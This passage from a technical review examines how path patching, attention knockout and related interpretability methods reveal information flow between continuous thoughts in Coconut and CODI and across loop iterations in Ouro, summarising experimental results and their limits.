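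Averages also have a drawback for latent arithmetic, because the midpoint between a vector that represents s₂ = 22 and one that represents s₂ = 43 may not represent any number.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding strong random noise to the embeddings of key words and replacing those words with similar ones. They recommend replacing words because noise can distort the results. In GPT-2 XL, the peak that appears to show where the model recalls facts was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. In the task with Mary and John, noise also made one head seem to work against the right answer, although that head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, the head largely stopped attending to the repetition, so the noise had probably broken the mechanism that the experiment was supposed to measure.

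Using a value from another prompt can also make the test more specific than adding noise, because it removes only the information that differs between the prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested which heads in GPT-2 small use a number to choose what follows it. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about an estimate, ending in a number and a hyphen, and it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added noise to one head's input, but was 88.0% when they gave the head a different number instead. The head seems to help the model recognize that a number is present, regardless of which number it is.

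The same issue comes up with latent thoughts. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of models that solve chemistry problems in latent steps, tests removing access to the latent states separately from replacing their content with another molecule's. If the thoughts work like a general prompt that helps with any molecule, removing them should hurt performance, while swapping them should have little effect. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) transplants the whole latent sequence from one problem into another and checks whether the answer shifts toward the donor's. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the answer changes, but it patches all the thoughts at once, so it can't separate the effects of their paths.

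Li and colleagues tried six replacements for a thought in a one-billion-parameter version of CODI: zeros, the average over all thoughts, the average for that thought's position, and three kinds of added noise. The pattern across steps was similar for all six, although the weaker and noisier replacements changed fewer answers. The choice of replacement may therefore greatly change the measured effect sizes while barely changing how the steps rank. They also acknowledge that strong interventions such as zeroing may push the model into states outside its usual range.

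Path patching can create unusual states even when every replacement comes from a real prompt. In the recipe above, thought four may receive s₂ = 22 from thought two and s₂ = 43 from thought three, which wouldn't normally happen on any one problem. We can't remove this side effect, because the method works by making two routes carry different values.

Some controls can at least show whether the damage is generic. Mu and Wang held queries, keys or values at their loop-one state in later loops, then repeated the test with the same kind of component at positions that the question didn't depend on. In this control, Ouro kept between 96% and 104% of its improvement from looping. The number of altered places alone therefore can't explain the damage at the relevant positions, though a mismatch between early and late states there still could.

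A control with an unrelated donor is just as useful. On ordinary two-hop questions, Mu and Wang corrected 63% of Ouro-2.6B's loop-one errors by inserting late queries in the last quarter of its layers. Late queries from an unrelated question corrected 33%, so only the 30-point difference is evidence that the queries carried something specific to the question.

### Restoring a path or corrupting it

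In the three-step example, corrupting one path in the clean run lowers y by 3, 3 or 4, the same amounts by which restoring that path raises it. The amounts match because the last steps only add. If we change the last line to y = z₃ · z₁, the clean output is 21 and the corrupted output is still 0. Restoring any single path then leaves y at 0, because one of the two factors is still zero. Corrupting the paths one at a time lowers y by 21, 9 and 12, which adds up to twice the total effect.

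Both sets of numbers are correct, because no path is sufficient when the others are corrupted, but each makes a difference when the others are intact. Latent arithmetic could easily show the same pattern, since the model also has to combine s₂ with x₃ to compute the two-hop sum. Wang and colleagues corrupt paths in an intact run, while Liang and Pan restore values in a corrupted one, so we shouldn't compare their effect sizes. Running both kinds of experiment is worthwhile for a path that matters to the conclusion.

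### Measuring the change

The flip rate is the share of examples in which a patch changes the model's final answer. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show what the answer changed to. Li and colleagues count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses the same overall rate and also measures the share of originally correct answers that stay correct.

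If the replacement comes from another prompt, we can also count how often the model switches to that prompt's answer. Liang and Pan replaced the vector at thought two with one from a prompt that had the same x₃ and a different s₂. The answer changed in 91.0% of cases, but it became the other prompt's answer in only 71.5%. In the 19.5% of cases where it changed to something else, the patch disturbed the calculation without cleanly transferring s₂.

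Logit difference detects smaller effects than flip rate does. It is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, where a logit is a token's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the clean answer is 39, the corrupted answer is 23, and the difference is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching a path into the corrupted run raises the difference to −1, the recovery, calculated in the same way as Liang and Pan's lift, is (−1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 30%. The model still answers 23, so the flip rate would be zero for this example.

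Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it finds components that work against the right answer. Probability can miss them, because if the corrupted run already gives 39 a probability close to zero, a harmful path can hardly lower it further. Logit difference also suits path patching because direct contributions to the final residual stream add up, and so do their effects on the logits, apart from the last normalization. However, it ignores every answer except the two it compares, so a patch that makes the model output 31 could count as a partial success if it lowers the logit for 23.

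KL divergence takes in every possible token. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Aswal and colleagues turn it into a recovery score:

recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean output, 0 means that it brought the output no closer, and a negative score means that it moved the output further away. The score is based on an average over the answer's tokens, excluding fixed wording such as "The answer is:", which would be nearly the same in any run. Li and colleagues use KL divergence for their arrows without comparing to a clean run, so their measure records any change from the original output, whether helpful or harmful.

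All these ratios become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar outputs, because the denominator is then close to zero, so it makes sense to choose input pairs with clearly different answers. Averaging signed scores can also hide effects, since a path that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half may average to about zero.

If a patch changes the first token of a longer answer, every later token depends on different text. Li and colleagues avoid this by supplying the correct answer one token at a time and measuring the model's prediction at each token.

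### How attention knockout differs

Attention knockout cuts a connection without replacing it. It sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes exactly zero. Liang and Pan did this in every layer and head to stop the answer position of their small CODI model from attending to the thoughts and the two markers around them. On problems the model had solved, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%.

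The method needs no second input or saved activations, so it is a good first test, but it is much less selective than path patching. It removes everything the answer position could get from a thought, including information that is the same for all problems. It also changes how much the answer position attends to every other position. For example, if its attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we block the first, the remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

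Knockout applies only to attention, so it can't cut the fed-back vector between two thoughts or the residual stream that carries a position from one loop into the next. We have to replace a vector for those connections.

When Liang and Pan blocked all the thoughts and markers except thought five, the model still got 47% of its answers right. But when they left everything readable and replaced the vector at thought five with the one from another prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in only 0.5% of cases. A likely explanation is that thought five holds a usable copy of s₂ that the answer position uses only when it can't read the earlier thoughts. The knockout tested whether thought five could supply the value by itself, while the replacement tested whether it could override thoughts one to four. Neither experiment was path patching. In the replacement, the new vector could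 affect the answer through thought six as well as directly.

### How many runs a full search takes

The cost of an exhaustive search depends mostly on how finely we divide the model. These are the numbers of patched runs for one pair of inputs, using the counts from the previous section:

| What the search covers | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| every connection among six thoughts and the answer | 26 |
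| every path from any of the six thoughts to the answer | 232 |
| every cache connection in a GPT-2-sized model, by layer and head | 3,024 |
| every connection between positions and loops in Ouro, for a forty-token prompt | 3,240 |
| every pair of heads at one position in Ouro-1.4B | 1,167,360 |

The figure of 232 is the sum of the path counts for the six thoughts (144, 55, 21, 8, 3 and 1). The figure for Ouro's positions and loops consists of 780 pairs of positions in each of four loops, plus 120 connections that carry a position into its next loop.

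Results from one pair of inputs aren't reliable, so each path has to be tested on many pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200. Testing all 232 paths on 200 pairs takes 46,400 patched runs, which is practical for a small model. At ten runs per second, testing all pairs of heads in Ouro-1.4B would take about 32 hours for one pair of inputs and about nine months for 200. Testing each receiver's query, key and value separately would triple these times.

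In Ouro-1.4B, working backwards from the answer for three rounds takes fewer than 5,000 runs per pair of inputs, instead of more than a million. The first round tests each head's direct effect on the answer scores at the final position, which takes 1,536 runs. The heads with large effects can then serve together as the receivers for the next round, which takes at most another 1,536. The search may drop a head too early, for instance because its effects on two receivers cancel out.

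The alternative is to estimate all the effects from gradients first and run exact patches only where the estimates are largest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

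## Paths between continuous thoughts: what experiments found

Exact path patching is computationally feasible for a six-thought model, but the main experiments on Coconut and CODI changed, removed or blocked whole thoughts instead, so most of their results are total effects. Two different interventions on the same model can sometimes still narrow down which path an effect takes, and the two-hop sums are the clearest example.

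### Copies of one intermediate value

Liang and Pan ran the two tests described earlier at each position of their small CODI model. One was the swap from a prompt with a different s₂ (the donor), and the other was the knockout that leaves only one thought or marker readable. The question tokens stayed readable throughout.

| Position | Swapped: model gives the donor's answer | Only readable source: model answers correctly |
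|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| thought 3 | — | 94% |
| thought 4 | — | 80% |
| thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| thought 6 | about 0% | 28% |
| closing marker | about 0% | 4% |

A swap at thought three still changed about half of the answers, and swaps had almost no effect by thought five. Yet the model could answer 80% of the problems with thought four alone.

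The explanation suggested earlier for thought five fits the whole table if the model stores a copy of s₂ at every thought. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden vectors, can identify s₂ at all six thoughts. A swap at thought one changes nearly all the copies because the model recomputes thoughts two to six from the new vector. A swap at thought five changes the last two copies and leaves the first four with the original value.

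Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the answer position divides its attention among the six copies as 30%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and the model uses whichever value gets more attention in total. A swap at thought one gives the donor's value all of this attention. A swap at thought two gives it 70%, at thought three 40%, and at thought five 10%, so only swaps at thoughts one and two change the answer. If we block attention to every copy except the one at thought four, the softmax raises that copy's weight from 10% to 100%, and it determines the answer.

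The opening marker shows the reverse pattern. A swap there has the largest effect of all, but the marker is nearly useless as the only readable source, so its information evidently has to pass through the thoughts. One likely reason is the limit on late cache reads. Later positions can read s₂ from the marker only after layer 2, but they can read it from thought one from the first layer on.

Of the two tests, only the knockout isolates a connection. When thought four is the only readable source, s₂ must enter the answer position directly from thought four's keys and values, because the blocked closing marker can't relay it. But the knockout doesn't show how s₂ reached thought four, since the thoughts could still attend to one another. It also doesn't show how much the answer position uses thought four when the other copies are available.

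Path patching could measure that by giving the answer position the donor's keys and values for thought four and freezing everything else. If the copy explanation is right, this should rarely change the answer, while replacing the keys and values for thoughts one to four together should usually change it. Liang and Pan's experiments don't include this comparison.

The swapped thoughts could have carried the inputs x₁ and x₂ instead of their result, s₂, because a donor prompt with a different s₂ must also have a different x₁ or x₂. The knockout makes this less likely. When all the thoughts and markers were blocked, the answer position could still read x₁ and x₂ in the question, but accuracy was only 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 numbers, so the answer position apparently can't compute s₂ from the inputs.

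### The last input takes another route

In Liang and Pan's experiments, patching in a clean vector at the opening marker recovered all the answers lost when x₂ was doubled. Patching thought one recovered about 80% of them, and patching thought two recovered about 70%. Patching the later thoughts recovered none, as we would expect if the first few copies outweigh the later ones.

When the researchers doubled x₃, patching a clean vector into any of the thoughts, at any layer, recovered none of the answers. Patching a clean vector into the answer position after layer 2 recovered all of them. So the thoughts compute s₂, while x₃ reaches the answer position separately, and the model combines the two there.

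Liang and Pan conclude that x₃ reaches the answer position largely directly from the question. The evidence for this route is the attention pattern, because the patch at the answer position shows only that x₃ is present there by the end of layer 2. But x₃ could also pass through the closing marker, where a probe can decode it almost perfectly. To separate the two routes, we could replace the keys and values of the x₃ token for the answer position alone, and then for the closing marker alone.

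### What changes when problems have more steps

A three-hop sum has two intermediate values, s₂ and s₃. In most of Liang and Pan's runs, s₂ became readable in the early thoughts and s₃ near the closing marker. Patching gave matching results. Patching the early thoughts restored answers lost to a corrupted x₁ or x₂, patching the closing marker worked best for x₃, and patching the answer position worked for x₄. The closing marker is therefore part of a route, and a graph without a separate node for it would miss this. But in some runs, only s₃ was readable.

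With four or more hops, the full chain of intermediate values can no longer be decoded from the model's thoughts. Usually only the last value can be, and sometimes the last two. In a seven-hop problem, for example, s₆ appeared in the early thoughts and s₇ in the later ones. Adding thoughts didn't bring back the missing values. Liang and Pan tried between one and twenty thoughts on 31-hop problems and found much the same pattern each time.

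They attribute this to how much earlier information a model can discard and still do the task. Different values can lead to the same next value, as in the earlier example of multiplying by 25. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 lose information this way because they share a factor with 50.

An early input may have no effect on the correct answer. If we draw inputs uniformly from 1 to 49, doubling the first input of a 31-hop problem changes the answer only about 1% of the time. If patching then found no path from x₁, that would reflect the task rather than the model.

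Forgetting is a weaker explanation at four hops, where doubling x₁ still changes the answer in about 74% of problems. A model that solves those problems must carry information about x₁ to the answer, even if it forms no intermediate value that a probe can detect. Patching supports this, since clean vectors at some thoughts recovered part of the accuracy lost to corrupted early inputs, and generally recovered more when the corrupted inputs were later.

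With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying by a nonzero number never loses information. CODI's accuracy, averaged over problems with up to 32 inputs, was 8.7% modulo 41 and 44.0% modulo 50. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both. Modulo 41, the last intermediate value also could no longer be read from the thoughts, and even two-hop problems no longer had a reliable trace of s₂.

Liang and Pan saw similar changes when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables, in which each operation maps 50 possible states to new ones. On five-hop problems, CODI showed the full chain when every operation merged some states, only the late values when some operations were reversible, and no clear chain when all of them were. The change at four hops is therefore specific to one task and one small model, and we shouldn't treat it as a general limit on continuous thoughts.

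Training on written steps also seems to shape these traces. When Liang and Pan removed the loss term that aligns the student's hidden vectors with the teacher's, the late intermediate values were still readable. The values disappeared when Liang and Pan also stopped training the model to write out the steps.

### Values stored in particular thoughts

Not every CODI model copies a value into all its thoughts. On three-step word problems, one built on Llama 3.2 1B stores the first intermediate result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with different intermediate results lowers accuracy, but an average from other problems with the same results leaves it unchanged, even if those problems have little else in common.

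This control is stricter than a swap between prompts with different values, because it separates the intermediate result from everything else in the vector. Replacing the fifth vector also produces the answer that the new value implies more often than a random vector does, though still not very often. These are total effects too.

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) describes CODI as alternating between storing numbers at even-numbered steps and calculating with them at odd-numbered steps. Interventions on numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the model had to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps. Storage in the third and fifth vectors may be the same pattern with different numbering.

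The cycle doesn't seem to come from CODI's training method, though. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation when they decoded hidden vectors from Coconut, and even from a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its steps. Their Llama version of CODI didn't show the strict alternation. Paths found in one CODI checkpoint may therefore not exist in another, even if both use six thoughts and the same training recipe.

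### Do long arrows mean direct connections?

The broadest map of influence between thoughts comes from Li and colleagues, who studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. They collect the arrows described earlier in a matrix, with one entry for each zeroed thought t and each later thought s after which the model answers:

W(t, s) = average KL(answer probabilities after s thoughts, the same probabilities with thought t zeroed)

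Six thoughts give 15 such entries. To make graphs, Li and colleagues dropped entries below a tenth of the largest and drew only the strongest remaining arrow out of each thought. For comparison, they divided written solutions into up to six steps and treated the vector at the end of each step as its state.

On GSM8K, the graphs for written reasoning were close to chains, with at least 60% of the total influence between neighbouring steps. The latent graphs had many more arrows that skipped steps. In Coconut, these arrows often ran from an early thought straight to the last one, while in CODI they varied more between base models. Li and colleagues conclude that information often bypasses the thoughts in between.

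The matrix can't establish this, because even a pure chain, where each thought directly affects only the next one, can produce long arrows. If the measured influence halves with every step, thought one has scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and its strongest arrow goes to thought two. If the influence instead grows by half at each step, the scores are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6, and the strongest arrow goes to thought six.

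| Chain in which influence | Strongest arrow from thought 1 | Share of influence between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| halves at each step | to thought 2 | 62% |
| grows by half at each step | to thought 6 | 17% |

The connections are the same in both cases. A graph with many skips may mean only that a disturbance grows as it moves through the thoughts, or that the answer is more sensitive to disturbances after the sixth thought, when the model normally answers.

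An arrow from t to s does not have to involve thought s, because when the model answers after s thoughts, the answer position can read thought t directly from the cache. For example, zeroing thought two could change the answer given after thought five without changing thought five.

The comparison with written reasoning has another problem. In an ordinary language model, the final-layer vector at the end of a written step is used only to choose the next word. In Coconut, the corresponding vector is the entire input to the next thought. If Li and colleagues overwrote just this vector in both cases, they made a much larger change to the latent model. Some of the difference between the graphs could come from this rather than from how the two kinds of reasoning work.

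We could test a skip from thought two to thought five by passing the zeroed thought two only to thought five, freezing thoughts three and four, and letting the answer position still read the original thought two. Ten of the 15 pairs skip at least one thought, so this would take ten extra patched runs per problem and intervention. If the effect of a skip remained under this test, that would be good evidence of a direct connection.

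Li and colleagues' results for the final answer don't depend on how we interpret the arrows. On GSM8K, zeroing a single thought changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models, often with the largest effect at a middle thought, so the thoughts are not interchangeable. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI with the same base model.

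### Removing thoughts and restoring them

Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with two control models. One is the placeholder model mentioned earlier, which follows Coconut's curriculum but has no feedback between thoughts. The other is a Coconut model whose training sometimes includes examples from other stages. The table gives accuracy with the thoughts present and with all of them removed.

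| Model | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Placeholders, no feedback | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% | 96.0% → 91.8% |

The large loss on arithmetic doesn't show that the model depends on the fed-back vectors, because the Llama model with placeholders has no such vectors and also lost most of its accuracy. That model can use the extra positions only through attention and the key-value cache. Testing whether Coconut depends on feedback would require changing the vectors it feeds back without changing the cache.

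The GPT-2 model trained with mixed stages did better on arithmetic without its continuous thoughts. It scored 39.1% without them, close to the 41.9% of the model that always writes its steps. Its training included examples with written steps, so removing the thoughts may have made it switch to writing out more of the solution.

Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on a different question and restored the vectors from the original question at one thought, at all the thoughts together, or at parts of the prompt. On arithmetic, restoring a single thought in the GPT-2 models recovered a little of the original output. In Coconut and CODI, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more than restoring any other position, even though the question in the prompt still had a different answer.

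The thoughts together can therefore carry enough information to override the question, but this test doesn't separate their paths. The small effects of single thoughts could mean that each holds a copy of the same information and is outweighed by the others, as in the two-hop model, or that each holds a different part of what the answer needs. We could tell these apart by corrupting one thought at a time in a clean run, which should do little harm if the other thoughts hold copies.

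The two tests gave different results for the Llama version of Coconut. Removing its thoughts reduced its arithmetic accuracy by almost two thirds, but restoring all of them in a corrupted run recovered almost nothing. Perhaps the model needs some thoughts to be present to answer properly, but gets most of the specific numbers from the question. The Llama version of CODI recovered strongly when all its thoughts were restored, so the base model alone doesn't explain the difference.

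### Readable search patterns without feedback

In ProsQA, a model must decide which of two categories something belongs to, given a list of statements such as "every A is a B". It can treat the statements as links in a graph and follow them from the starting point. Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut's thoughts and found several possible next categories early on, with increasing probability on those that lead to the correct one. They interpreted this as a search that follows many branches at once.

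Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern in Coconut and also found it in the placeholder model. The placeholder model can't pass a growing set of candidates from one thought to the next as a fed-back vector, so the pattern is not evidence of such a path. The GPT-2 model with mixed stages has feedback and showed the opposite pattern, with its probability on the correct branches falling as the search went deeper.

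The patching results also suggest that the answer hardly depends on these thoughts. Restoring them had close to no effect on ProsQA, even when Aswal and colleagues restored them all together, whereas restoring the prompt worked well. (Amplifying certain directions in the thoughts could still change answers, so the route to the answer exists even if the model makes little use of it.)

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached a similar conclusion by making the models answer early. On ProsQA and on PrOntoQA, a similar set of logic problems, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of their six thoughts to reach their final answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it to reach theirs. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI did need some of their thoughts, but the other models needed a larger share of their written steps.

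Coconut beat models that answer immediately, but it had learned from written solutions that those models never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer at once, write out steps, or use continuous thoughts, so every mode benefited from the same data. On the two logic datasets, Coconut then did no better with continuous thoughts than when answering at once, and CODI's results in those two modes were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The written solutions had apparently helped by improving training, not by giving the model something to compute in its thoughts at test time.

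### Shortcuts past the thoughts

A model can answer without using its thoughts at all if the question contains an easier clue to the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained Coconut versions of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then gave each model the thoughts from a different question on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and did the same with written reasoning.

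In the Llama 3 model, swapping thoughts changed accuracy from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping thoughts changed 8–23% of answers and swapping written reasoning changed 53–75%. In other tests, Zhang and colleagues skewed which option was usually correct or added a passage loosely related to the answer, and found that Coconut relied heavily on these cues.

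The swaps provide little evidence about Coconut on tasks it has learned to solve with thoughts, because the team trained the models on PrOntoQA, where the thoughts seem to do very little, before testing them on MMLU. But the result shows that a model can produce thoughts for a question and then hardly use their content when answering.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports a similar weakness in other Coconut-style models. Transplanting all the thoughts from another problem changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The paper gives thin evidence for its description of early thoughts as causal hubs. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. A small gradient-based edit toward the correct answer changed 24.1%, so a thought can influence the answer quite strongly when edited in the right direction,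 even though transplanting thoughts has little effect.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* shows how a shortcut can develop during training. In 405 of 500 ProsQA test problems, changing one link in the graph makes the other option correct. Over ten epochs, as training replaced more written steps with continuous thoughts, the accuracy of a GPT-2 version of Coconut on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, the share of its correct answers that switched to the other option when the link was changed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

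The model was still accurate on edited problems whose answer stayed the same, so the editing itself did not cause its errors. It had stopped using the link that determined the answer. Information about that link could have travelled through the thoughts or directly from the question, so this result doesn't show which route the model had stopped using. In a separate test, replacing all the thoughts with noise also changed fewer and fewer answers as training continued. CODI responded poorly to the edits from the start.

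Coconut began to lose responsiveness when its reasoning became fully latent. Delaying that stage delayed the loss, which suggests that the training schedule helped cause it. Training the thoughts directly on the steps they had replaced kept the model more responsive later on.

The same paper reports on separate Coconut models trained on two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one in which the model had to produce the number. As training went on, noise in the thoughts mattered less on the first version and more on the second. Open-ended arithmetic is therefore better suited to finding paths through the thoughts than a two-choice puzzle, since a model trained on the puzzle may have few such paths left.

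## Paths across loop iterations: what experiments found

The most informative experiments on Ouro replace only the queries, keys or values at chosen positions, because replacing everything that passes between two loops reveals nothing about the model.

### Moving late queries into loop one

Mu and Wang gave Ouro short scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours. Four lines give the colour in each box, and four more give each person's box. If box D contains blue and Bob has box D, the colour in Bob's box is blue. The model has to combine two facts through the box, which Mu and Wang call the bridge. They compared the model's scores for the four colours only, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

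After loop one, both sizes of Ouro correctly answered at least 95% of questions about a single fact, such as which box Bob has. On the two-hop questions, the 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 58% after loop one to 94% by loop three, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model improved from 65% to 99.5%. So on this task, the extra loops mostly help the model combine facts it can already look up separately.

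The query transplant mentioned earlier tests what changes between the loops. On two-hop questions that the model answered correctly only in loop three, Mu and Wang transplanted the final-position queries from loop three into loop one of the same prompt, matched by layer and head, and then read the model's prediction at the end of loop one.

Earlier positions can't attend to the final one, so their keys and values stayed as loop one had computed them. In a converse experiment, Mu and Wang left the queries unchanged and moved late keys and values into loop one.

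| Moved from loop three into loop one | Errors corrected, Ouro-1.4B | Errors corrected, Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| queries from the same question | 89.8% | 96.9% |
| queries from another question | 23.7% | 20.6% |
| keys and values of the two relevant facts | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| keys and values of all earlier positions | 13.7% | 11.2% |

(The last two rows come from a second set of scenes, in which the late queries corrected 86.7% and 98.2% of errors.)

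The keys and values from loop one therefore already contain enough information to answer most of these questions, but loop one's own queries don't retrieve it. Queries from another question did no better than guessing and didn't make the model favour the other question's answer.

The correction is more convincing in the larger model. When Mu and Wang let Ouro-2.6B generate its answer freely after loop one, transplanted late queries led it to the right colour in 89.6% of cases, compared with 20.3% for queries from another question. Ouro-1.4B doesn't generate a colour after loop one, with or without the transplant. In that model, the late queries only change which of the four colours ranks first, usually by a small margin. Mu and Wang tested the transplant only on questions that the models got wrong after loop one, so we don't know how many correct answers it would make wrong.

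### What the late queries look for

The late queries could carry the answer, the box to look up, or the line of the prompt that contains the answer. To find out which, Mu and Wang took queries from a donor prompt that is about the same person but gives them a different box.

Suppose Bob has box D in the recipient prompt, and its first four lines say that box B contains red, D blue, C yellow and A green. In the donor prompt, Bob has box B, and the third line says that B contains green. Each explanation predicts a different colour. The table shows how often the model favoured each colour at the end of loop one, before and after the swap.

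| If the donor's queries carry | Predicted colour | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing the model uses | blue | 56.3% → 15.5% | 68.0% → 9.0% |
| the box | red | 10.5% → 45.0% | 10.3% → 48.0% |
| the answer | green | 15.3% → 13.3% | 11.5% → 8.2% |
| the line | yellow | 17.8% → 26.2% | 10.2% → 34.8% |

The most common result was the recipient's colour for the donor's box, so the queries mainly specify what to look up. But this result made up less than half of the predictions, and in the larger model more than a third followed the line instead. Mu and Wang didn't vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes, so their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The percentages were similar when they swapped the queries within loop three, which suggests that the results don't come from combining late queries with early keys and values.

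An experiment on attention patterns had a similar result. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B to work out who holds a letter after several people have passed it on. They also trained an extra layer that steers the model's state before loops two to four. They then copied either the donor's attention pattern alone or the donor's whole head output into sixteen heads of loop four.

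Copying only the attention pattern made the heads attend where the donor's heads had attended, but they still retrieved the recipient's values. The model gave the answer this predicts in 71.1% of cases. Copying the whole output produced the donor's answer in 93.8%. On questions with eight transfers, the unsteered model got every answer wrong. Copying in attention patterns from the steered run corrected 248 of 256, while patterns from the wrong loop corrected none. The released Ouro may not work the same way, since Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned and steered their model.

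### Holding queries and facts at their loop-one state

Mu and Wang held one component at a time at its loop-one state, testing queries as well as keys and values. The table shows how much of the improvement in accuracy between loops one and three remained. A negative number means accuracy fell below its loop-one level.

| Held at its loop-one state | Gain kept, Ouro-1.4B | Gain kept, Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
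| queries at the final position | −12% | −14% |
| keys of the two relevant facts | 72% | 54% |
| values of the two relevant facts | 1% | −62% |
| keys and values of all earlier positions | 35% | −6% |

Holding the facts at their early state hurt performance a lot, but moving late facts into loop one helped very little. Both results make sense if the model uses the updated facts mainly to build its later queries. Late facts would then be of little use to the queries in loop one, and late queries that were already built would no longer need the updates. Mu and Wang suggest this path, from the facts in one loop to the final position's queries in a later loop and then to the answer, but they haven't tested it.

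Answering any question requires suitable queries, so Mu and Wang added a control question of the same length that names the box directly. It asks for the colour in box D, which Bob has. Holding the queries at their early state lowered accuracy by 38 points on the two-hop question and 21 on the control in Ouro-1.4B, and by 35 and 5 points in Ouro-2.6B. Late queries therefore matter more when the model has to work out which box is meant. The comparison is weaker evidence for the larger model, which already answered 96.5% of the control questions correctly after loop one, leaving almost no later improvement for the intervention to remove.

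Holding only the values of the line about Bob's box fixed removed about three quarters of the gain in the smaller model and all of it in the larger one. A second route may explain this. The lines about people come after the lines about colours, so Bob's line can attend to the line about box D and pick up "blue". The final position could then read the colour from Bob's line without looking up box D. Holding the values fixed interrupts both routes, so this experiment can't distinguish them.

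### How far the query result extends

Each transplant moves 384 queries in Ouro-1.4B and 768 in Ouro-2.6B, one for every layer and head. Loop one doesn't have to compute which box to look up, because each layer receives queries already computed in loop three. We therefore can't conclude that any single vector encodes which box to look up, or say where the model computes this. The transplant also doesn't follow a path in the unrolled graph, because no connection runs from loop three back to loop one.

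Probing each loop for the box might not show where the model identifies it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives Ouro word problems with the answer a + b − c and looks for the unwritten sum a + b. A probe could read a + b from a vector that holds the answer and a copy of c, even if the model never computed that sum, so the second study added controls for such combinations. In the first two studies, a + b was not readable before the model began its answer.

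The query result is also weaker on other prompts. When Mu and Wang reworded the scenes or added distracting lines, late queries corrected 44–77% of Ouro-2.6B's errors. When the scenes had sixteen people, boxes and colours, late queries corrected 20–25% of errors in both models, although guessing is also much less likely to succeed in those scenes.

On natural two-hop questions with supporting passages, transplanting late queries corrected 33.6% of Ouro-2.6B's errors, while transplanting queries from an unrelated question corrected 19.4%. (The larger effect reported earlier came from patching only the last quarter of the layers.) In Ouro-1.4B, the figures were 7.4% and 6.3%, even though looping raised its accuracy on these questions by 15 points. That improvement must come from something the transplant doesn't reproduce.

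Mu and Wang repeated the crossed swap on natural questions with Ouro-2.6B. The model followed the donor's bridge 27.7% of the time when given the donor's queries and 26.2% when given queries from an unrelated question. There is good evidence that late queries direct a lookup in the synthetic scenes, but not that they do so in ordinary text.

### Making a model finish another prompt's computation

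Other experiments replace the whole vector at one or two positions and let the remaining loops run. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow arrows around a cycle of sixteen nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of steps. The main model has four layers that run eight times, and it receives the prompt only at the start.

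The team took a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. After a chosen loop, they copied the donor's vectors into the original prompt's run at two positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit. They patched both because some nodes have two-digit numbers, and patching only the first position usually left the second digit unchanged. On six-step questions, copying the vectors after loop two made the model give the donor's answer every time in two of the three main training runs. In the third run, this happened only when they copied the vectors after loop six.

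The copied vectors therefore determine which walk the model finishes, but they could do this by storing the current node, the donor's starting node, or other information about the donor's walk. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues used a donor with the same starting node as the recipient but a different cycle. If the vectors stored only the current node, the model should continue from the donor's current node along the recipient's arrows. This happened more often than chance in only one of five training runs, and even in that run its share peaked at 19%. The evidence that the model carries a reusable "current node" from loop to loop is weak.

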